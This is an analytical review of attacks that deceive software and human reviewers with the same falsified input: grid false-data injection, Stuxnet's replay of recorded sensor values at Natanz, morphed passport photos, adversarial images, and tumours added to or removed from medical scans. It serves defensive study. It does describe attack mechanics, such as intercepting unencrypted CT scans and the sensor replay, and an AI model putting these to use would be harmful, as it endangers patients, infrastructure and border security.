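Securing either meter in the two-meter example defeats the basic attack, because changing one reading alone leaves a large residual. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2013) cites a proof of the general rule that protecting a set of basic measurements, as many as there are unknowns, is necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable attacks. If the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state, any error in the estimate makes it disagree with at least one of them.

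For the largest test grid, this means protecting about 300 of the 1,122 meters. The 2013 paper treats that as too expensive to do all at once, and works out the fewest meters to protect in order to secure whichever quantities matter most. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes another approach, a greedy algorithm that selects which meters to protect on a limited budget. Protection can mean a locked building, or authentication that reveals whether anyone changed a reading on its way to the control centre.

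Another response is to add independent measurements. Engineers had already proposed using phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, to verify readings that nothing else could check, but they were thinking mainly of faulty meters. An extra instrument helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't falsify it as well. If the example had a third meter that also read x, the attacker would only have to add 5 to that reading too.

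### Stuxnet's recording of normal operation

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines an analysis of the software's code with details of the plant taken partly from Iranian television footage.

The plant fed uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a system to keep each cascade running when some of them failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves closed to isolate it. If pressure then built up in the neighbouring centrifuges, an exhaust valve let gas out. One Siemens S7-417 industrial controller managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades.

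An early version of Stuxnet placed itself inside this controller, between the sensors and the plant's own control program. It normally passed the signals through unchanged. Before an attack it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and during the attack it replayed them in a loop to the control program, the software alarms and the control-room screens. The control program kept running, but its commands no longer affected the valves. The screens showed the pressure at each stage of a cascade. They also showed a figure that was probably the difference between that pressure and its target, which an operator would watch for signs of trouble.

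Meanwhile, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The code was designed to let the pressure reach about five times its normal level, or to move on after roughly two hours.

The attacker that Liu and colleagues describe has to calculate readings that agree with one another. Stuxnet replayed readings recorded while the plant was running normally, so they already agreed. The weakness of this method is that a 21-second recording would repeat about 340 times in two hours. A program written to look for exact repeats could have caught the repetition, but a person watching the pressure figures probably would not have.

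One safeguard did not depend on the recording, because small separate controllers operated the exhaust valves using their own pressure measurements. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers recalibrated the controllers' pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The attackers thus seem to have needed a second deception for the one check with its own source of data.

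The attackers also planned for how engineers would explain the damage. The Institute for Science and International Security noted in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that attacking only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious. Langner likewise concludes that the attackers aimed to wear the rotors out early so that sabotage would look like poor reliability.

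### What is firmly established about Stuxnet

The replay is among the best-supported parts of the story, because two teams found it in the code. Langner (2011) dates his publication of it to November 2010 and Symantec's confirmation to February 2011. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reported that the valve attack was incomplete and disabled in the versions then available, but Langner doubted this. McDonald and colleagues largely settled whether the attack had ever worked when they found an older version, submitted to a public malware scanner in 2007, with the valve attack fully implemented.

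Popular accounts often attribute the recording to the wrong attack. Later versions of Stuxnet left the valves alone and changed the speed of the centrifuges, raising it from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 or lowering it almost to zero. Langner found no replay of sensor signals in this attack. The code suspended the plant's control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any display that read them would have shown the last normal values. Symantec, by contrast, reported in its dossier that Stuxnet recorded earlier speeds and played them back to Siemens's monitoring software. Either way, the display would have looked normal, but Langner could not find the Siemens software on any screen in the footage of the Natanz control rooms.

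Much less is certain about what happened in the plant. Langner says the effect of the valve attack is unknown, as do McDonald and colleagues. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used inspectors' reports to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Ordinary failures could reach 10% a year, or around 870 centrifuges at Natanz, so losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. They considered Stuxnet a plausible cause but could not rule out badly made parts. Iran's president said software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

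*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) relies on interviews with anonymous officials, who attributed the operation to the United States and Israel. They said it disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they dated this to the summer of 2010, months after the centrifuge replacements described in the inspectors' reports.

### The operators' side of the story

The grid mathematics and the Stuxnet code both show that one stream of false data can disable an automated check and a human check together. Neither is evidence of how advice from an AI system affects people's judgement. The people at Natanz saw ordinary-looking numbers and heard no alarms, but they had no recommendation to accept or reject. If they missed the attack, that would not be evidence of automation bias, because checking the screens more carefully would not have revealed it.

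The little that is known about the staff's reaction comes from Sanger. He reports a rumor at the International Atomic Energy Agency that the Iranians had come to distrust their instruments and had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. The story is second-hand, but the tactic makes sense, because their observations did not pass through the infected controllers. Langner points out that anyone in the hall without ear protection should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again.

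## Passport photographs that match two people, 2014 to 2026

A border officer can look directly at the traveller, whereas the staff at Natanz mostly saw the centrifuges through their screens. But the officer and the face-recognition software that compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph both depend on that photograph being accurate. In face morphing, a fraudster blends photographs of two people into one that resembles both. If the blend is good enough, the same picture misleads the software and the officer separately, so this is shared-input deception.

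*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea of a passport photograph that matches two people with a story about a wanted man who asks a friend for help so he can take a flight. In the usual version of the fraud, the friend has no criminal record and applies for a passport using a blend of both faces. The passport office sees a reasonable likeness of the friend and issues the passport, and the wanted man travels on it. Watermarks and special inks don't expose the fraud, because the passport is genuine.

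Busch (2023) describes German activists who blended a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and received an authentic German passport in 2018. He also cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months. In these cases, someone was selling Albanian citizens a route to Canada as a professional service. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphed photographs.

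Nobody knows how many morphed photographs got through. About half of the 20 agencies in a survey by iMARS, a European research project, had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. People rather than software had spotted most of them. This is weak evidence that people are good at spotting morphs, because agencies without detection software can only rely on their staff to find them, and the morphs that everybody missed aren't counted.

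### Why the software accepts both people

Face-recognition software turns two photographs into a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A passport photograph may be ten years old, so the threshold has to be low enough to allow for ageing, different lighting and a new haircut. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance for NIST, that a morph tends to score lower than a genuine photograph of the traveller but higher than a photograph of a stranger. A threshold low enough to accept genuine photographs can therefore also accept a morph. Raising it would stop more morphs, but it would also turn away more people carrying their own passports.

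Better face recognition has not solved the problem of morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running evaluation, counts a morph as successful only if both contributors match it, with the threshold set so that one in 10,000 comparisons between different people produces a false match. In a May 2026 update, NIST's Mei Ngan showed that leading developers' algorithms had become much less likely to reject genuine matches over seven years, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible. This may be because an algorithm that can recognise someone after ten years of ageing can also recognise that person in a blend of two faces.

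### How often people accept a morph

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, tested people and a phone in separate experiments. In the first, 28 volunteers acted as passport officers and decided whether a face matched a passport photograph. Nobody told them about morphs. They accepted 68% of photographs that blended the face equally with another person's, compared with 8% of photographs of someone else. In another experiment, a Samsung phone with a morph stored as its owner's picture unlocked for one of the two people in the morph on 27% of attempts. The phone's matching was generally strict, since it never unlocked for a picture of the other person alone and sometimes refused its user's own picture.

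A warning seemed to help a great deal. Robertson and colleagues told another 42 volunteers about morphs, showed them examples and advised them to look for the ghostly outline of a second face. These volunteers accepted only 21% of the equal blends. Some spotted every equal blend and others only 14%. They also had an extra button marked "morph", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the button.

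The ghostly outlines were visible because the researchers had not retouched the pictures. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, removed such flaws by hand and found that the benefit of training largely disappeared. In one task, volunteers picked the morph from a pair of pictures and were told the right answer after each attempt. They were right 51% of the time and did not improve over 20 attempts. In another experiment, people judging single pictures were right 57% of the time after reading tips written for these particular morphs and 54% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. A simple computer model trained on similar pictures was right 68% of the time, so the pictures still contained evidence of blending that people missed.

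Kramer and colleagues also tested their morphs on a university campus. Students approached 1,410 strangers, showed each a passport-sized picture and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers said yes to 83% of genuine photographs, 49% of morphs and 16% of photographs of another person. Of the 470 who saw a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like computer manipulation when asked why they might not accept it as an ID photo.

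These more polished morphs were accepted less often than the crude ones of 2017. Retouching hides the signs of blending, but it does not make the picture look more like the traveller. Kramer and colleagues had only 48 people to pair up, so some pairs were not very alike, and in nearly every pair the morph resembled one person more than the other. For the better-matched member of each pair, the morph was accepted 62% of the time. A criminal who can choose among many possible accomplices should find a closer match than the researchers did.

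After answering, the strangers read a sheet of tips and said whether they suspected the picture was a morph. They suspected 64% of the morphs, but also 36% of the genuine photographs. An officer who acted on suspicions like these would delay more than a third of honest travellers.

Professional experience helps less than one might hope. Ferrara's group had already found border guards to be no better at detecting morphs than university students and employees, as Kramer and colleagues note. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, then tested 469 people who check identities for a living, from more than 40 countries. Each saw a trusted picture beside a suspect one and decided whether the suspect picture was a morph. Their accuracy, averaged over morphs and genuine photographs so that guessing would score 50%, was as follows:

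| Group | Accuracy with a trusted picture |
|---|---|
| **Students** | 57% |
| **Border guards** | 65% |
| **Face-comparison experts** | 73% |
| **All professionals** | 64% |

Accuracy fell to 59% among the 410 professionals who also judged suspect pictures without a trusted one for comparison, as an official handling a first passport application might have to. Longer training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference when a trusted picture was available. The four automated detectors that Godage and colleagues tested did better than the people on average. The professionals knew they were looking for morphs, so an officer with a queue of travellers and no particular reason for suspicion would probably notice fewer.

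The 64% in Godage's study can't be used to estimate how many impostors would cross a border. An officer who doesn't notice a morph, or has never heard of morphing, can still refuse a traveller who doesn't look enough like the picture, as about half of the strangers on the campus did.

### Software that looks for morphs

Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph and look for traces of blending. According to NIST, they can catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but only if developers trained them on morphs made with the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the border gate. The best of these catch between 72% and 90% of morphs, and their performance depends much less on which software made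 the morph.

In May 2026, Ngan described one leading detector of the second type, which would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. Its usefulness depends heavily on how rare morphs are. If one traveller in 10,000 carried a morphed passport (the true figure is unknown), then among a million travellers the detector would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest people, so only one alarm in 140 would be real. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

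A detector also gives the officer another recommendation to weigh, so Ngan and Grother explain what to do after an alarm. An investigator can look for a scar or mole that appears in only one picture, compare the shape of the ears, or check fingerprints if the passport holds them. Fingerprints are especially useful because officials usually collect them in person, so a forged photograph does not affect them. A passport office can also search its old photographs to check whether the new one resembles two people. But Ngan and Grother prefer to keep morphs out altogether by having a trusted attendant take the photograph.

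### What the software's verdict does to the officer

All the acceptance rates above come from people or software judging alone. Border officers may see that the software has accepted a morph as a match before they decide. They could then accept such morphs more often than usual, either because pictures that mislead the software are also harder for people to judge or because the software's result influences their decision.

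There is now good evidence for the first possibility with ordinary photographs. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, collected pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms had mistaken for the same person, and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers without revealing the algorithms' verdicts. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the pairs that the software would match only at a fairly lax setting, and 21% of those it would match even at a setting that allows just one false match in 100,000 comparisons. Stricter software therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer is less likely to catch the ones that remain. Some algorithms' false matches were also much harder for people to detect than others', even though the algorithms were about equally accurate.

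Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether the verdict itself changes people's answers. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of difficult faces on paper and analysed the answers of the 343 who had correctly judged some celebrity faces included as a check. Some volunteers saw no verdict. Others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. The researchers chose these labels themselves, marking each pair "same" for half the volunteers in each labelled group and "different" for the other half. Any difference in the answers therefore came from the label, not the faces.

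Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same", 17% when it was labelled "different" and 19% when it had no label. The labels changed how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer would call them the same. They did not measurably reduce volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, which one would expect to fall if volunteers had stopped looking at the faces. This is a milder form of automation bias than the one in Skitka's cockpit experiments.

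Of the volunteers, 18% said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face and 8% said they distrusted a computer's, but labels from both sources influenced them about equally.

These results can be set beside the campus experiment. The table gives the share of cases in which people accepted a photograph that was not simply of the person in front of them or in the other picture:

| Verdict shown | Photograph of someone else | Morph |
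|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19% (Howard), 16% (Kramer) | 49% (Kramer) |
| **"Different people"** | 17% (Howard) | None found |
| **"Same person"** | 25% (Howard) | None found |

We can roughly estimate the missing figures by assuming that the software's verdict shifts people's judgement of morphs as much as it shifted their judgement of Howard's ordinary pairs. In Howard's study, each verdict moved the volunteers' cut-off by about 0.11 standard deviations on the scale psychologists normally use for such decisions. Starting from 49%, a "same" verdict would raise acceptance of a morph to about 53%, and a "different" verdict would lower it to about 45%. On this estimate, the photograph accounts for most of the wrong acceptances, and the software's approval adds a few more. A correct rejection by the software would help only slightly, because people would still accept nearly half of the morphs.

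The effect at a border could well be larger. Howard's labels were right only half the time and the volunteers had no special reason to believe them, whereas an officer may have seen the software be right for months. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks made the faces harder to compare, and a good morph is also hard to judge. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports that people also rely on the algorithm more when they are short of time. But officers have more at stake than volunteers and can question the traveller, which could reduce the effect.

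A traveller whom an automated gate accepts may never meet an officer. Officers mainly see the people the gate has rejected, most of whom are honest travellers with a bad photograph or a changed appearance. Howard and colleagues suggest that officers could get into the habit of dismissing these rejections as errors. An officer might then overrule the software when it has correctly rejected a morph, and let the traveller through.

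No study found so far shows people morphs together with an algorithm's verdict and measures their final decision. Existing experiments could be adapted to do this without much difficulty. Researchers could repeat the campus test with "match" or "no match" displayed beside the picture, use both morphs and unaltered photographs of the other person, and recruit working officers as judges.

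## Altered images shown to people and to machines, 2018 to 2026

A morphed passport photograph misleads a border officer because it looks like the wrong person. Researchers long assumed that adversarial examples would not mislead people in this way. The alterations made computer vision models confuse a panda with a gibbon, but a person saw at most faint noise in the same picture, so the person seemed a reliable check on the machine. If software reported cancer in a mammogram that still looked healthy, a radiologist would presumably notice the mismatch. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* makes this argument about noise added to medical images, but warns that an attacker could mislead both the software and the radiologist by altering the anatomy shown in the image.

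The radiologist's check on the software works only if the alteration doesn't change the radiologist's own reading and the radiologist trusts that reading over the software's. Radiologists often trust the software instead, as the experiments with wrong suggestions on mammograms showed. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that nobody had thoroughly tested whether such alterations affect human readings.

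### Alterations designed for a network and shown to people

Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on the tendency of alterations that work on one model to work on others. They designed each alteration to work on ten networks at once, and gave some of them a filter that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does.

Then 38 people looked at the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to say which of two things they had seen, such as a cat or a dog. The alteration changed a pixel's colour values by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. It was visible as a texture, but someone with time to look could still recognise a cat. For comparison, participants saw pictures with the alteration turned upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but almost never changed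 a network's answer.

Participants made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. A follow-up by much of the same team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), seems to describe the same experiment, because the number of participants matches in every group. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in errors, and an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

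Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures that fit neither of the two classes on offer. Someone sorting cats from dogs, for example, might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". On average, participants chose the class that the alteration favoured more than half the time, which random noise would not explain.

A fifteenth of a second is hardly enough time to see a picture properly, and Elsayed and colleagues report that the alterations generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, and people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suspect that alterations this large sometimes hide a part of the picture that people need, which could also account for some of the original effect.

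They therefore turned to much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 on the same scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat:

- In one experiment, the photograph did show a cat. The researchers had altered one version to make networks more confident of that and the other to make them less confident.
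- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat" and the other had the mirror image of that alteration.
- In the last, one version had an alteration towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like version in some rounds and the more truck-like version in others.

In all three experiments, participants tended to choose the version that a network would choose. The confidence interval for the shift away from an even split was 3 to 5 percentage points in the experiment with real cats and 5 to 7 points in the others. The cat-and-truck experiment is the most convincing because participants' answers differed by question even though the two pictures were the same, so they can't simply have been choosing the less distorted version.

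That result also bears on an older disagreement about whether people and networks see anything in common in adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate how a machine would label them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of that agreement to guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

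### Why a biased choice is not a misreading

The effect on people is real but tiny. With the smallest alteration, participants in the cat-and-truck type of experiment gave the answer the alteration favoured 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the alteration gave that answer 85.3% of the time. Measured in standard deviations, as psychologists do for such choices, the difference between the two pictures was about 0.07 for people and about 1.5 for the network, some twenty times as large.

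The experiment's design also reveals an influence that would normally make no difference. If both pictures obviously show an omelette, the omelette doesn't help people decide which is more like a cat, so even a very weak hint can tip the choice. In ordinary recognition, the omelette determines the answer. Suppose someone recognises cats 97.7% of the time, which puts a typical cat two standard deviations on the correct side of the decision threshold. Moving it 0.07 standard deviations towards the threshold would reduce that rate to about 97.3%. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what was in them, the participants made few mistakes even with the largest of the small alterations, whereas the networks changed their answers outright.

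However, these results apply to alterations designed with ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and found that alterations designed with some of them severely disrupted human perception. The alterations were larger than those the networks had learned to resist, but much smaller than the usual difference between two natural photographs. Small changes can therefore mislead people, although people seem nearly immune to the kind that most easily misleads an ordinary network.

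Work on mammograms suggests a reason. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) showed images from 720 breast examinations to ten radiologists and to neural networks. Most of the images were blurred to varying degrees. When the abnormality was in soft tissue, blurring made the networks worse at recognising cancer but had no effect on the radiologists. The networks used fine detail that the radiologists ignored, and much of it lay outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. Blurring affected both the networks and the radiologists when the abnormality was tiny calcium deposits, which appear as white specks.

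An attacker who changes only fine texture could therefore mislead the software without the radiologist noticing. To mislead both, the attacker probably has to change the anatomy that the radiologist reads. A change that large in a photograph makes it hard to say whether viewers are wrong, because a picture that everybody takes for a dog may have become a picture of a dog. A medical scan is easier to judge, because altering the file does not change whether the patient has cancer.

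### Tumours added to CT scans and removed from them

Mirsky and colleagues built software that alters the anatomy shown in three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks out the middle and has a neural network fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. A network trained on scans of nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across adds a probable tumour, while another trained on scans with only tiny harmless nodules fills the gap with healthy-looking lung. The software then adds noise to match the rest of the scan, blends the edges and pastes the cube back. The process needs no human artist, so malware could carry it out inside a hospital network.

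The researchers also tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they waited one night for cleaners to open the doors, then took 30 seconds to install a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. The computer intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the scanner had sent without effective encryption.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty had added cancers, 30 had had their cancers removed, and 20 were authentic, half of them with cancer. The prize-winning screening model assessed the same scans. The table shows how many patients each misdiagnosed:

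| | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer added (30 scans)** | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Cancer removed (30 scans)** | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| **Authentic (20 scans)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near-perfect results on authentic scans show that the forgeries caused almost all the errors. By these counts, the radiologists missed 90% of the removed cancers, slightly below the 94% given in the paper's introduction. The paper's description of the model as "fooled completely" is also slightly overstated, because the model still classified four of those patients as ill.

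Afterwards, the radiologists judged that about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed some follow-up. More experienced radiologists rated the tumours as more malignant. Only one radiologist had noticed anything odd, some noise near the site of one removal. The radiologists were looking for large nodules and spent about ten minutes on each scan, and the scans averaged more than 200 slices, so they had little reason to check an unremarkable patch of lung for signs of editing.

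### What a warning changed

Mirsky and colleagues then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind (added cancer, removed cancer, authentic with cancer and authentic without). The radiologists still misdiagnosed the patients in 9 of 15 readings (60%) for added cancers and 13 of 15 (87%) for removed ones. Mirsky and colleagues also report rates of 70% and 90%, which are the averages if the screening model is counted as a fourth reader that was wrong every time.

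The warning therefore helped with added cancers and hardly at all with removed ones. That makes sense, because a radiologist can look closely at a suspicious tumour but not at one that has been removed. When the radiologists tried to pick out which healthy-looking areas had been edited, they identified only two of the 30 removals they judged, and they reported five removals where nobody had changed anything.

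Fifteen readings of five scans are too few to measure the benefit of a warning precisely, and some of that benefit came from one radiologist who spotted a telltale pattern in several of the added tumours. The same radiologist did much better against cruder forgeries, in which the researchers automatically pasted in tumours cut from other patients' scans. The radiologist recognised all ten forgeries but also mistook three of the ten authentic scans for fakes. As with passport morphs, a warning helps most when the forgery has visible flaws.

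The radiologists also had little confidence in their decisions. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that someone who expects to be wrong often may choose not to report a suspicion.

### Altered mammograms and the effect of training

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* applied a similar technique to mammograms. The researchers, led by Qianwei Zhou, trained diagnostic software on mammograms from a Pittsburgh hospital system, then altered the ones they had kept for testing, adding signs of cancer to healthy images and removing them from cancerous ones. The software had originally got 363 of the images right, and it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%).

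Removal fooled the software on 42 of 44 cancers, and addition fooled it on 209 of 319 healthy images. The difference may be due as much to the software as to the forgeries, because the software had missed 30 of the 74 genuine cancers in the test set and so already tended to call images healthy. The study tested only one product, so it doesn't show whether a better one would have been harder to mislead.

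Five readers specialising in breast imaging, four attending radiologists and one still in advanced training, then looked for fakes. They first studied 100 images they knew to be real, and then judged another 100 without knowing that these were all real too. Two readers recognised about 90% of these as real, but the other three only 53% to 60%. The images had less than a third of their original pixels, which may have made genuine mammograms look strange.

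In the main test, half of 436 images were fake, and the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The researchers then showed them 100 training examples. Each consisted of a real image, its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two, with no explanation. Finally, the readers judged 440 new images. The table shows their results before and after training:

| Reader's experience | Fakes identified, before | Fakes identified, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
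|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14 years** | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| **13 years** | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| **12 years** | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| **7 years** | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| **Under 1 year** | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The two most experienced readers became significantly worse at recognising real images. The reader with 13 years' experience gained almost exactly as much accuracy on fakes as they lost on real images, as one would expect if they had become more suspicious of every image. The reader with 12 years' experience became better at telling fakes from real images, catching many more fakes while losing little accuracy on real images. The least experienced reader became less suspicious and missed more fakes. Average accuracy across all five readers was 64% both before and after.

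This was a weak form of training, since nobody explained the differences or told the readers when they were wrong. Practice can help in other settings. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine participants, none of whom had heard of the technique behind the images, tried to tell synthetic heart scans from real ones. Their average accuracy was no better than guessing at first, but was about 20% higher on a second attempt. However, they were learning to recognise the output of one generator, and an attacker can use a different one.

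The mammogram study gave the software and the readers different tasks, so their error rates can't be compared directly. The software gave a diagnosis, and fakes fooled it 69% of the time. The readers said only whether an image was real, and they took fakes for real between 29% and 71% of the time. A reader who takes an altered image for a real one might still see a trace of the original cancer, or might decide that the added tissue is harmless. The researchers list the effect on radiologists' diagnoses as a question for later work.

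The readers also had less information than they would in a clinic, where a radiologist can normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and read the clinical notes. A large tumour that has disappeared without treatment should raise suspicion of forgery, although a large tumour that was absent a year earlier is not proof of it. Earlier images would not help if the attacker had altered them too.

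### Radiographs made by a chatbot

By 2025, making a convincing medical image no longer required a specially trained network. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, to make X-ray images of chests, spines and limbs, and mixed 77 of them with 77 real ones. Seventeen radiologists from six countries, with between zero and 40 years of experience, took part in the study, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

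At first the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the quality of each image, gave a diagnosis and could mention anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said some images were AI-generated. Blum reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% had not known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays, which may explain why so few raised the possibility.

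The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to classify each one. Their mean accuracy was 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Their mean accuracy was 70% on another set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a specialised generator called RoentGen.

The 41% is the share of radiologists who mentioned AI-generated images, whether or not they found all 77. The 75% is the share of images classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Because the two figures measure different things, the study does not show that a warning raised detection from 41% to 75%. The 41% is also imprecise because it comes from only 17 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 64%.

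The radiologists' 75% accuracy covers real and fake images together, so the share of fakes they caught could be different. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. If that figure refers to the ChatGPT images, the radiologists caught about 80% of them and must have called about 30% of the real images fake to average 75%. That rate of false alarms would be unworkable in a hospital. Blum adds that the radiologists were equally confident about real and fake images, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to pick out the doubtful cases.

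Experience did not measurably help, although specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. Tordjman said the fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. A forger who knows about these flaws can try to correct them.

Four language models that accept images also classified the ChatGPT images as real or synthetic. According to Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, GPT-4o was 85% accurate, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The two best models came from OpenAI, whose model had also made the images, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen set. A model that is good at recognising images from its own family may therefore not be good at detecting forgeries in general.

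### Newer generators and images based on a real patient

Tordjman's team collected its data between April and August 2025. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google. They wrote prompts from real radiology reports and made four synthetic chest X-rays for each of 320 patients with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. Four radiologists judged whether each image was real or synthetic, and between them identified 45% of the synthetic ones.

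That is much lower than the 80% or so in Tordjman's study, but Wang's radiologists were also much less willing to call an image fake, and accepted 92.4% of the real images as real. Averaging the accuracy rates for real and synthetic images gives 69% for Wang's readers and 75% for Tordjman's. Most of the difference in fakes caught may therefore come from how willing the readers were to call an image fake. Wang's readers did not know that four-fifths of the images were synthetic, and someone who expects fakes to be rare will call fewer images fake.

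The radiologists caught 56.1% of the images that the generators made from text alone. They caught only 34.0% when the generators also had a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. For the OpenAI model, the figure was 30.2%. This comparison is the more important result for an attack on a patient, because an attacker inside a hospital network would have the patient's own X-ray to start from.

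The radiologists agreed little about which of these images were fake, so a second reader would catch some that the first missed. If their judgements were independent, two readers would between them catch about 56% of the fakes but also flag about 15% of the real images. Readers' errors are unlikely to be independent, so both figures would probably be lower.

After the main test, Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the altered images they had missed, each now beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists then picked out more of the altered images. However, they knew that exactly one image in each pair was altered, and a clinician looking at a single X-ray has no such information.

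### What would happen if the radiologist saw the software's answer

None of these studies showed radiologists the misled software's output before they decided. Only Mirsky and colleagues had people and software diagnose the same altered images. In the mammogram study, the software diagnosed the images, but the readers judged whether they were authentic. Tordjman's radiologists gave diagnoses in the first phase, but the language models only had to tell real images from synthetic ones. An X-ray generated by ChatGPT also does not show a real patient, so no diagnosis of it can be right or wrong in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues tested no diagnostic software.

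The CT results give a minimum for how often a radiologist and the model would both have been wrong. The most experienced radiologist and the model each missed 26 of the 30 removed cancers. Even if they were never right about the same patient, they both missed at least 22, or 73%. The minimum for the least experienced radiologist and the model is 24. At least 29 of the 30 added cancers misled both the model and any given radiologist. A hospital that got the two opinions separately and compared them would usually have found that they agreed.

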